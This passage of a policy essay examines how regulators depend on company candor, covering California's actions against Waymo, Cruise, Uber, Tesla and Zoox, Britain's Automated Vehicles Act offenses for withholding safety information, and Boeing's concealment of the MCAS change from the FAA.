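But the DMV could have been much harsher under the new rules. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that an imminent hazard is also a ground for revoking a permit. The DMV had found such a hazard and chose only to exclude freeways.

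The type of fault probably influenced that choice. Waymo's failures had happened on freeways, so keeping the cars off freeways removed most of the danger. Cruise's car had pulled away after misreading a collision, which could happen on any street, and Pony.ai's rounding error could presumably shut the system down anywhere. The obvious partial restriction for faults like those is to require a safety driver, and the DMV did roughly that in both cases by leaving the companies their safety-driver permits. Waymo's size may also have helped, since a full suspension would have affected far more riders, though the DMV did not mention this.

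Candor may still have mattered. If the DMV had believed that Waymo was hiding incidents on city streets, it would have had little reason to let the cars keep driving there. But a freeway ban takes less trust to enforce than most limits. Anyone can see a driverless Waymo on a freeway, whereas the DMV would have had trouble checking the cap on Cruise's fleet without Cruise's own count.

Partial restrictions could also make companies more willing to report problems. A company in Pony.ai's position could lose its entire driverless program over one crash, so it has a strong reason to describe that crash as favorably as possible. It has less to lose by being honest if the likely penalty for a fault is a few months without freeways. But a milder penalty also gives the company less reason to prevent the fault, and Waymo's ban was its second freeway stoppage in six months.

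The DMV will have to trust Waymo more to lift the ban than to enforce it, because most of the evidence for lifting it will have to come from Waymo. The company told NHTSA in 2025 that it had corrected how its cars behave around school buses, and in July 2026 that every car capable of driverless operation had the construction-zone software. Violations continued after both statements. Nothing suggests that Waymo was lying either time, but the DMV has good reason to want more than the company's assurance that the next fix works.

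## Uber, Tesla and Zoox: disputes over whether the rules applied

Cruise, Waymo and Pony.ai had all applied for permits, so the DMV could question them and revoke their permits. Uber, Tesla and Zoox each argued at some point that their vehicles did not need an approval that a regulator might have expected them to seek. A company that wins such an argument can be honest with a regulator while telling it very little.

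### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over. It had no testing permit, though about 20 other companies had one and the application cost only $150. The DMV told Uber that same day to stop, but the company kept going for a week.

Anthony Levandowski, who ran the program, argued that the cars were not legally autonomous. California defines autonomous technology by what it can do. The current definition, given in the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person." Uber's cars needed a person to monitor them, so Levandowski reasoned that they fell outside the definition, just like Tesla's Autopilot.

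The wording gave Uber's reading some support. But California had created its permit for testing with a driver behind the wheel, and the companies that held one were also using drivers to monitor unfinished systems. Under Uber's reading, hardly any company would have needed the permit, and one with a worse system would have had a stronger case for testing without it.

Uber had no permit for the DMV to suspend, so on December 21 the agency revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit, and Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Uber got a California permit the following March but kept testing heavily in Arizona.

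The move to Arizona affected what officials could learn. California required permit holders to report crashes and, once a year, how often a human had taken over from the software. Arizona required no such annual report. In March 2018, five days after one of Uber's cars in Arizona killed someone, the New York Times reported from internal documents that the cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo's cars in California had averaged about 5,600 miles, a figure anyone could calculate from the DMV's published reports. The two companies may have counted interventions differently, but the gap is large enough that a regulator would have wanted to ask about it.

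### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Mattioli (2018) pointed out in *Autonomy in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the authorities had to rely on Uber's willingness to share what the car had recorded in order to find out why it hit her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path from scratch. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left but waited one second before acting, because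 Uber had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

That left the woman in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but blamed Uber for the conditions that made it likely. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, seldom checked whether its operators were paying attention, and had no safety division or formal safety plan. The board attributed these failures to an "inadequate safety culture." It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor and recommended that the state make companies submit a plan for managing such risks before testing.

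Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, so Arizona could act quickly once someone had died. It's less clear that California's permit would have prevented the death, because in 2018 California also allowed a single test driver and wouldn't require a safety case for another eight years. But California would at least have had Uber's record of interventions, and some reason to ask whether one person was enough.

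### Tesla's drivers in the Bay Area

Levandowski had a point about Tesla. In July 2025 the company began selling rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in cars driven largely by software called FSD (Supervised), with an employee in the driver's seat. Tesla classifies the software as Level 2 on a widely used scale of driving automation, meaning it steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and remains responsible. California counts a car as autonomous only at Level 3 or above. According to the CPUC's order, Level 2 cars neither need nor qualify for the DMV's autonomous vehicle permits, so they also fall outside the CPUC's autonomous vehicle program.

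Tesla therefore carries passengers under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind limousine companies hold. When a podcast host mentioned a paid Tesla "robotaxi" ride in March 2026, a CPUC official replied that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

The closest comparison is with a company that carries paying passengers in autonomous cars with a safety driver.

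| | Autonomous car with a safety driver | Tesla's Bay Area service |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Yes | Yes |
| DMV autonomous vehicle permit | Required | Not available for Level 2 |
| CPUC permission | Charter-party permit and autonomous vehicle authorization | Charter-party permit |
| Regular CPUC reports on automated service | Quarterly, on trips, mileage, vehicles and incidents | None |
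| Crashes the company must report to NHTSA | Serious crashes, and many that cause only property damage | Crashes with a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or an injury risk to people outside a vehicle, such as pedestrians |

Waymo asked the CPUC to extend the quarterly reports to carriers that use Level 2 systems. Tesla (2025) objected in its November reply that this would confuse two distinct technologies, burden the commission with data "of little value," exceed its authority, and discourage carriers from using software that prevents crashes. Tesla added that the CPUC could ask about a particular trip or consult the crash reports that NHTSA collects.

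Some of this is reasonable. Driver assistance is common in ordinary cars, and regulators don't need quarterly reports from every ride-hailing driver who uses lane-keeping. Waymo also has an obvious interest in seeing a competitor face more paperwork. But Tesla's operation is much closer to a robotaxi test program than to a driver with lane-keeping, because Tesla wrote the software, employs the drivers and runs the fleet. In earlier comments, Tesla (2025) reported more than 40,000 rides in California by the end of October, nearly all of which had used FSD at some point.

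Tesla also compares itself with Waymo when the comparison is favorable. In February 2026, it told the CPUC that its cars had completed every ride during the San Francisco power outage that stalled Waymo's (Tesla, 2026). The commission might well want to know that, but it is awkward for a company arguing that the two services are too different to report the same data.

Tesla's safety figures are hard for the CPUC to check. By October 2025, the company had reported three crashes in the Bay Area service to NHTSA and attributed none of them to its software. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, someone rear-ended the Tesla. Tesla also claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles for drivers using its driver assistance anywhere, against one per 702,000 miles for American drivers generally. That comparison is weak because it doesn't adjust for road type or car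 age, and because a human was supervising the software. It also can't show how often the human had to step in, which a regulator would most want to know before allowing the cars to drive unsupervised.

### What the classification costs Tesla

Driving under the Level 2 label does not advance Tesla toward California's higher permits. The company has only the entry-level DMV permit, for testing with a safety driver, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. The DMV has said that this permit does not cover commercial passenger service (San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*). Tesla has logged 562 test miles under it since 2016 and none since 2019, according to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026). Tesla needs 50,000 test miles to apply for driverless testing. In early December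 2026, it still appeared to have no autonomous vehicle permit from the CPUC.

For more than a year, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been saying that a driverless service in California was months away and waiting on regulators. Tesla did nothing in 2025 to obtain their approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026). Tesla was more candid here with the state than with the public, telling the CPUC that its cars had drivers who were responsible for the driving.

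The companies also disagree about how to regulate the way these services are described to the public. Waymo wanted the CPUC to stop Level 2 carriers from calling their services "robotaxi" or "self-driving," and Uber also asked for rules against misleading descriptions of these cars. Tesla replied that state law already prohibits misleading advertising. The California DMV had found in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" broke that law. On February 17, 2026, the same day that the CPUC received Tesla's comments, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would avoid a suspension of its dealer and manufacturer licenses by changing its marketing. The existing law did work, but it took more than three years from the DMV's first accusation.

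Tesla has been more willing to call its service autonomous elsewhere. Since June 2025, it has run what it describes as an autonomous ride service in Austin, Texas, with some of its remote staff working from the Bay Area. In August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorized it to operate up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles around Las Vegas in the first year of its permit, five times the limit for Waymo. A day before the authority's vote, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* a grant of only ten cars, with a 45-mph limit, so the larger figure may not indicate how many cars Tesla could run at first.

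Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Tesla was also using the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in some American cities and had begun selling it to selected customers. Tesla's California argument, which relied on calling its system driver assistance, can't apply to a car with no controls for a driver. If a customer's car carries passengers, regulators will have to decide who reports its failures. Tesla told the CPUC in 2025 that privately owned driverless cars should operate under the manufacturer's permits, with the same reporting duties as a company fleet. That would keep the duty of candor with the manufacturer, which has the data.

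### Late reports, blacked-out narratives and missing data

When Tesla referred the CPUC to NHTSA's crash reports in November 2025, NHTSA was already auditing how Tesla filed them. NHTSA (2025) had identified numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. The rules required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla submitted some in a single batch and others over time. It blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

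NHTSA opened the audit that August to establish the cause and extent of the delays and whether the fix worked, according to *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). It followed up with a formal request for information in the fall. A data fault is a plausible explanation, since a company trying to hide crashes would be unlikely to report them in a batch later. But the CPUC would have been relying on those reports to learn of crashes in Tesla's service, and Tesla filed some of them months late.

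Tesla also withheld the most informative part of its crash reports from the public. In the data NHTSA published in 2025, Tesla had marked the narratives explaining how its Austin robotaxi crashes happened as confidential business information. Waymo and Zoox let the public read theirs. When the Washington Post sued NHTSA for more of Tesla's crash data, Tesla argued in court that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed.

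That could well be true, and NHTSA sees the full narratives. But crash investigators have had trouble with Tesla's data before. Mattioli notes that after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, federal investigators found that most of the recorded data was in a proprietary format that only Tesla's software could convert. After another death in 2018, the NTSB said it was "unhappy" that Tesla had publicized selected facts before the investigation was finished.

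The most serious case began with a crash in Florida in 2019. A driver using Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. Smith, the legal scholar, wrote in his letter to the senators that Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data from the crash. After an independent expert recovered the data from a module in the car, Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its own servers. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

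Tesla's lawyer told the Washington Post that the company had not thought it had the data, and conceded that it had handled the matter clumsily. Tesla maintained that the driver alone was to blame, because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The dispute over the missing data was between Tesla and the people suing it, so the case doesn't show that Tesla misled a regulator. Smith judged that companies like Tesla had been "at best, sloppy" with safety-critical data.

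Even sloppiness would matter to a regulator, because it can't require a company to hand over a record the company believes it doesn't have. Without the lawsuit, the data might never have come out. Smith adds that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts would have sent them to private arbitration.

### Zoox certifies a car with no steering wheel

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did apply for California's permits, but it had a dispute with NHTSA. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals, windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, according to the CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026). Several federal standards assumed a human driver who would need such equipment. A company that can't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but it must explain why its vehicle would be safe enough without the missing part.

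In 2022 Zoox announced that it did not need an exemption because it had certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no federal official had to agree. In February 2023 Zoox began carrying employees on public roads in California with the DMV's permission. The next month NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for the certification, including whether Zoox had devised its own test procedures or decided that some standards did not apply to this kind of vehicle.

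Zoox had practical reasons to avoid the exemption route. In February 2022, General Motors asked NHTSA for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise vehicle that also had no steering wheel. GM had to lay out its safety argument in the request, which it withdrew in 2024 without having received a decision. Because Zoox had certified its own vehicle, it could start without waiting for an exemption, and it was driving on public roads for much of that time.

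The dispute ended in August 2025, after NHTSA had made vehicles built in the United States eligible for a faster exemption program for research and demonstrations. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption and closed the inquiry, and Zoox agreed to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met the federal standards. The agency did not publicly settle whether the original certification had been false. The exemption also let NHTSA attach conditions to Zoox's operations and withdraw its permission, which it could not do before. Zoox still needed a separate exemption to charge for rides.

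A smaller version of the dispute continued at the CPUC, which had exempted Zoox from inspection rules for parts its vehicle doesn't have. Waymo suggested a fairly strict form of candor, in which a company should notify the commission if a change made its original justification for an exemption untrue. Zoox opposed having to attest to its justification at all. It wanted staff to judge the arguments in its request, and proposed that a company apply again if its circumstances changed. The proposed decision would let an exemption continue as long as the facts supporting it stay materially the same.

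### Leverage over companies outside the permit system

In these disputes, regulators used other permissions the companies needed as leverage. The DMV controlled Uber's vehicle registrations and Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars, and NHTSA could offer Zoox an exemption. Most of these were poor tools for obtaining information. When the DMV revoked Uber's registrations, the company left for a state that required less. The threat to Tesla's licenses led it to change its advertising but produced no data on how its cars drive.

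Regulators can't deter a company by threatening to revoke a driverless permit it doesn't have. Stricter duties for permit holders can even make this problem worse. For example, California's new monthly reporting requirement for test cars gives a company whose system is near the boundary between driver assistance and automated driving another reason to call it driver assistance. Developers have considerable control over that label because the automation levels depend partly on what the developer designed the system to do.

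California could draw the boundary based on how a company uses its system. The rule could apply to companies that carry paying passengers in their own fleets and whose own software does most of the driving. It would then cover Tesla's Bay Area service, and would have covered Uber in 2016, but would not cover a ride-hailing driver who uses lane-keeping. The CPUC has been considering what to require of Level 2 carriers since August 2025, but its proposed decision of September 2026 did not address them.

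A less ambitious remedy is to separate the duty to report from the need for a permit. NHTSA's crash-reporting order already does this by covering both driver assistance and automated driving, which is the only reason the agency could audit Tesla's late reports. The California Legislature's *SB 572* (2025), in its amended form, would make manufacturers of Level 2 cars report crashes under state law. A company that successfully argued it didn't need a permit would still have to tell the state when its software was involved in a crash.

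## Britain's law: approving the company as well as the car

In California, the DMV mostly judges the car when it grants a permit, and the company's honesty matters most when the agency wants to revoke it. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government judges the company earlier, because it must approve both the vehicle and a company that answers for it before the vehicle may drive itself on Great Britain's roads. A company that then withholds safety information it had a duty to provide can be guilty of a crime. At the end of 2026, most of these provisions are still not in force.

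### Authorizing the vehicle and the company

The transport secretary makes the decisions under the Act. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Vehicle Certification Agency will carry out authorization. The vehicle first needs type approval, a check against technical standards.

The vehicle must then pass the "self-driving test." It passes if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if nobody is controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Because "acceptably" is vague, the government must also write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department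 for Transport was still consulting on the statement in 2026, and the secretary can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement.

A car can pass the test for some places and conditions and fail it for others, and the authorization lists the ones it passed for. A British version of Waymo's freeway ban would remove motorways from the list.

Each authorization must also name an "authorized self-driving entity," usually a company, responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test. The government must write regulations designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this company is of good repute and in good financial standing, and can competently meet its duties. The company needs sound finances because it has to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life, as well as any penalties.

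If the car can travel with nobody aboard who is ready to drive, the Act also provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journey. The operator must detect and respond to problems, and it faces the same three tests. For failures like Waymo's, the self-driving entity would answer for software that drives into construction zones, and the operator would answer for a hotline that leaves dispatchers on hold. A robotaxi company might well hold both roles, and the government has promised an integrated scheme for companies that do.

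The secretary can suspend an authorization if the company has failed to meet a requirement, or if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test everywhere it is supposed to. Good repute will be one of the requirements, so a company whose cars drive well could apparently lose its authorization for dishonesty. The secretary can also suspend an authorization on suspicion alone while investigating. That power would have been useful to the California DMV when it suspended Cruise without being sure that the cars were unsafe.

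### How officials would judge good repute

The Act doesn't define good repute. The Department for Transport plans to build on the rules for bus and truck licensing. Under those rules, a person is not of good repute if they have unspent convictions (those recent or grave enough that the law still counts them) for serious or relevant offenses. The department has suggested looking at the criminal records of the company and its senior people, character references, and any discipline by a professional or regulatory body.

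The interim rules for passenger services are broader. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), an applicant must show that it is "fit and proper" to run the service. Officials may consider whether any regulator has modified, suspended or withdrawn the applicant's permits.

Most of this evidence shows whether someone has already caught the company doing wrong. Cruise would probably have passed in early 2023, before the DMV had restricted it. The interim test also doesn't separate permits lost through dishonesty from those lost through bad driving, so Waymo's freeway ban could count against its repute even though the DMV did not accuse it of hiding anything. Officials can, however, look at the reasons for a restriction.

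The test may be more useful once a company is operating, because regulators would then be judging conduct they had seen. Under the interim guidance, breaking permit conditions, or failing to report changes that require officials to amend the permit, can damage a company's repute and affect its later applications.

### Compelling companies to provide information

Regulations under the Act may require a company to collect and share information, and to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for what it tells the government. Cruise had nobody in charge of briefing its regulators.

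The government can also demand specific information or require the company to produce someone for an interview. This can be anyone who does or did paid work for the company, even if they have no other connection to the United Kingdom. As written, that covers the Cruise contractors whom Quinn Emanuel could not interview and Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines. A company that gives up its authorization must still answer for the period when it held one. If a company ignores a demand, or seems likely to, officials can get a warrant to search its premises.

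Separate government inspectors will investigate crashes to find their causes, as other inspectors do for air, rail and marine accidents. They can require anyone to hand over information or leave evidence undisturbed. They may report facts that imply blame but may not give an opinion on who is to blame.

### The offenses and who can commit them

The UK Parliament created several offenses concerning information. All of them also carry fines.

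| Offense | What the prosecution must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Giving false or misleading safety information | The company gave the government information that was false or misleading in a way relevant to safety | 5 years |
| Withholding safety information | A regulation or formal notice required the information, and the company failed to provide it as required | 5 years |
| Destroying, altering or suppressing safety information | Someone did this to keep required information from reaching the government accurately | 5 years |
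| Disobeying an information or interview notice | The company failed to comply, or gave a materially false or misleading answer | 2 years |
| Aggravated offense | Someone committed one of the three 5-year offenses, accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured a person | 14 years |

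Information is relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. For the first two offenses, prosecutors don't have to prove that the company acted knowingly, and to avoid conviction the company must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The accused can defeat the aggravated charge by proving that the original offense no longer significantly affected the risk when the incident happened.

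A company can't go to prison, so the prison terms matter mainly to individuals. When a company gives false safety information or withholds it, the nominated individual is guilty too, unless they can prove that they took precautions and exercised diligence. This applies even if the company has a defense. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offense or connived in it. The government can prosecute the company or fine it under civil law, but not both for the same conduct.

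### Why silence is a crime

The offenses grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, both official law reform bodies. The review ended with *Automated Vehicles* (2022), whose recommendations covered the liability of senior managers and the nominated person, and aggravated offenses for death or serious injury.

The argument for punishing companies that withhold information is that the Department for Transport expects to rely on information from self-driving entities to judge whether their vehicles are safe. If only false statements were criminal, a company with bad news would be safest telling the regulator as little as possible. An omission can also do as much damage as a lie, because either can lead the regulator to leave a dangerous car on the road.

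Industry groups have worried about how broad the rules are. In the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), a technology trade association argued that regulators should act against permits over serious or systemic problems, not administrative errors. techUK, which represents technology companies, warned about the burden of approval and reporting processes that international rules already cover. Neither objected to the criminal offenses themselves, but concern about small errors is more pressing when the penalty is prison and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. The 5-year offenses cover only information relevant to safety, and withholding it is a crime only if a rule or notice required it. The 2-year offense of disobeying a notice covers anything the notice asks for, whether or not it is relevant to safety.

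Criminal penalties could also make employees less willing to talk. The Act generally stops prosecutors from using a person's compelled answers against them, but not in prosecutions for the information offenses. An engineer who admits in an interview to leaving something out of a report could be providing evidence for their own prosecution. The inspectors' work partly addresses this problem because it is not meant to establish blame and the Act restricts what they may disclose.

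### Cruise's conduct under the British offenses

Suppose the Act had been fully in force in October 2023, with Cruise as both the self-driving entity and the operator, and the British government in place of the American regulators.

| What Cruise did | Would it be an offense? | What the case would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed a summary of the crash that left out the dragging | Probably, as misleading information | Whether the omission made an otherwise accurate summary misleading |
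| Played a video in briefings without explaining the dragging | Uncertain | Which video officials saw, and how much of it |
| Filed a written crash report that left out the dragging | Very likely | Whether the reporting rules covered what the car did after the impact |
| Missed a deadline for sending footage | Probably, if the request was a formal notice | Whether Cruise could prove due diligence |
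| Kept quiet after noticing that officials had missed the dragging | Only if a regulation or notice required Cruise to speak | The wording of that requirement |
| Told reporters that the car stopped immediately | No | Nothing, because the offenses cover only information for the government |

Prosecutors could easily show that the dragging was relevant to safety. The written report would be the easiest part to prosecute. The drafter's claim that he did not know about the dragging would not clear the company, because dozens of his colleagues had discussed it that morning. Cruise would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions to get such facts into its reports. American prosecutors charged Cruise with intending to influence an investigation, but British prosecutors could win a conviction without proving any intent.

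Individual managers would be harder to convict. Several leaders knew about the dragging before Cruise filed the report, but prosecutors would have to show that a particular manager consented to or connived in leaving it out.

The aggravated offense punishes silence that leaves other people exposed to a known danger. It would not apply to the woman's injuries, because they happened before Cruise withheld anything, but it would apply if another Cruise car had dragged someone afterward.

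The Act's main weakness (fifth row of the table) is that it contains no general duty to volunteer information or correct a regulator's mistaken impression. It leaves the government to decide which duties to impose, and the government has yet to finish the regulations that will determine whether British law requires candor or only accurate answers and complete forms.

### What applies at the end of 2026

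Most of the Act's passenger-permit provisions took effect on May 15, 2026, but the civil penalties did not, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. From January 7, 2027, companies will be able to use certain marketing terms only for authorized vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. California had a less direct way to settle the dispute over what Tesla may call its software. The government planned another consultation for the second half of 2026 and regulations from the second half of 2027, Business Car reported. The offenses of giving false safety information and withholding safety information are not due to take effect until that later stage.

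Until then, a company can run a driverless pilot if the government lists its cars as self-driving and the company gets an exemption from the vehicle rules they can't meet. To carry passengers, it is also expected to get a permit. Officials review the company's safety case and audit its processes. Unlike officials in California, they also carry out their own spot tests on roads and tracks and in simulation.

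A permit applicant must show good repute, adequate finances, operational competence and a plan for passenger safety. For a taxi-like service, the applicant also needs the consent of every local taxi licensing authority in its area. By contrast, San Francisco's agencies could object but not block the decision when California let Waymo and Cruise expand.

The Department for Transport requires permit holders to report critical incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. These include collisions and dangerous events that hurt nobody but could reasonably have led to a crash. Waymo's drives into construction zones would probably have counted as critical incidents, although they did not clearly fall under the American reporting rules.

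After a reported incident, the company should give the agencies all relevant data. If investigators formally request data, the company should also help them understand it. Cruise's practice of letting a video "speak for itself" would fall short of that. But much of this comes from guidance, which regulators enforce mainly through the conditions they attach to a company's permissions.

The Department for Transport can suspend or withdraw a permit if the applicant made a false statement of fact, even unknowingly. In urgent cases, officials can suspend a permit before hearing from the company. One respondent to the government's consultation wanted civil penalties available from the start, arguing that they would be a more proportionate response to minor violations than changing a permit.

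Pilot permits will last only 12 to 18 months, although the legal maximum is five years. San Francisco's agencies found that robotaxi companies cooperated best while a permit decision was pending, and a pilot operator that wants to keep operating will face another decision within 18 months.

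## Boeing and the FDA software pilot: regulators that relied on the company

British officials do not yet know how well they can judge a company's repute, but two American regulators have already based part of a safety decision on confidence in a company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX airliner, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a five-year pilot to test whether a good appraisal of a software company could shorten the review of its medical products. It ended the pilot in 2022 without adopting the idea.

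### How the FAA delegates certification

The FAA must find that a new airliner meets federal safety standards before airlines can fly it. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer's own employees check and approve some designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA decides which approvals to delegate and supervises the employees who make them.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate this work, since Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider does and the agency is short of engineers. But Boeing pays the people who approve its designs. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the lead administrator of Boeing's delegated unit was a company vice president.

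The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited the arrangement after the crashes. It found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure Boeing's delegated employees were independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight control software until after the first crash. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing also struggled to balance supervision with their own certification work. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that these weaknesses remained almost two years after the second crash.

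The House committee's Democratic staff went further and accused the FAA of "regulatory capture," meaning it had come to serve the company it regulated. They argued that if an airplane could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

### What Boeing's pilots kept from the FAA

The FAA delegated work to Boeing and also relied on it for information. One FAA group decided whether the 737 MAX was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need to switch to it from the previous 737, and depended on Boeing's technical pilots to explain what had changed. The account below comes from the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), in which Boeing admitted the facts.

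Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have required a full-flight simulator, and airlines would have lost revenue while their pilots were away for training. In 2014, the employee who led the technical pilots wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

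The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and made its nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that airliners almost never make. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. In June 2015, Boeing told the training evaluators, correctly at the time, that MCAS could activate only in such a turn, between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound.

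Boeing later extended MCAS's speed range down to 0.2 times the speed of sound, so the system could also activate at low speed, including around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training evaluators. In August 2016, the evaluators provisionally approved Level B training, assuming Boeing would make no significant changes to the plane's systems.

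That November, the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it had not been a lie, because nobody had told them. Both points were fair until then, but the two men now knew the FAA had relied on outdated information, and neither corrected it. When an FAA evaluator asked about the simulator session soon afterward, the chief technical pilot did not mention the change. A week after the session, he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the FAA's training report because the system operated "outside normal operating envelope." He repeated the request in January 2017.

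The FAA published the report that July without mentioning MCAS, and required only Level B training. As a result, U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials also omitted the system.

This is a clearer failure of candor than Cruise's. Boeing's employees wrote down that they had misinformed a regulator, and they had nearly two years to correct it before anyone died. The case also shows why candor has to include updating earlier statements, since the 2015 briefing became false only when Boeing changed its software. Other FAA staff knew about the change, but Boeing's technical pilots understood that the training evaluators depended on them. An agency that splits its work between offices can't assume that a fact given to one office has reached another.

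Boeing's admission is better evidence of what the FAA did not know than of what any individual intended. Prosecutors charged only one person, the former chief technical pilot, and a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in 2022.

### The crashes and the 2020 reform

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air gave false readings on both flights. MCAS acted on only one of the plane's two sensors and repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

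Disclosure might have helped the pilots. The Lion Air plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the system that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record what they had done, and the next crew never found out.

*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the fraud case, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The House committee more convincingly blames a combination of failures, including the design, Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react, and the FAA's weak oversight. The training evaluators learned of MCAS's wider range after the first crash, and the planes kept flying until three days after the second. By then, the FAA's failure to act on what it knew was a bigger problem than missing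 information.

Boeing was still not fully candid with the FAA after the first crash. The chief technical pilot's colleague, who had since taken over that job, told the agency that he had not known about the change. He also caused Boeing to give the agency a presentation that omitted the 2016 messages and stated that the two sides had agreed to remove MCAS from the training report.

Congress changed the certification system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) linked the reform to the committee's investigation. The act requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, even if the agency has delegated the work. It also requires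 the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and prohibits managers from interfering with them.

The law made candor about software like MCAS a specific duty, but the FAA has been slower to fix its own procedures. As of June 2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remained open. Under one, the FAA would write procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that Boeing had misled, including a requirement to formally document its approvals.

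### How the fraud case ended

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, which its *Criminal Information* (2021) dated from November 2016 to December 2018. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years in return for a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The penalty equaled the amount Boeing had saved by fraudulently avoiding simulator training.

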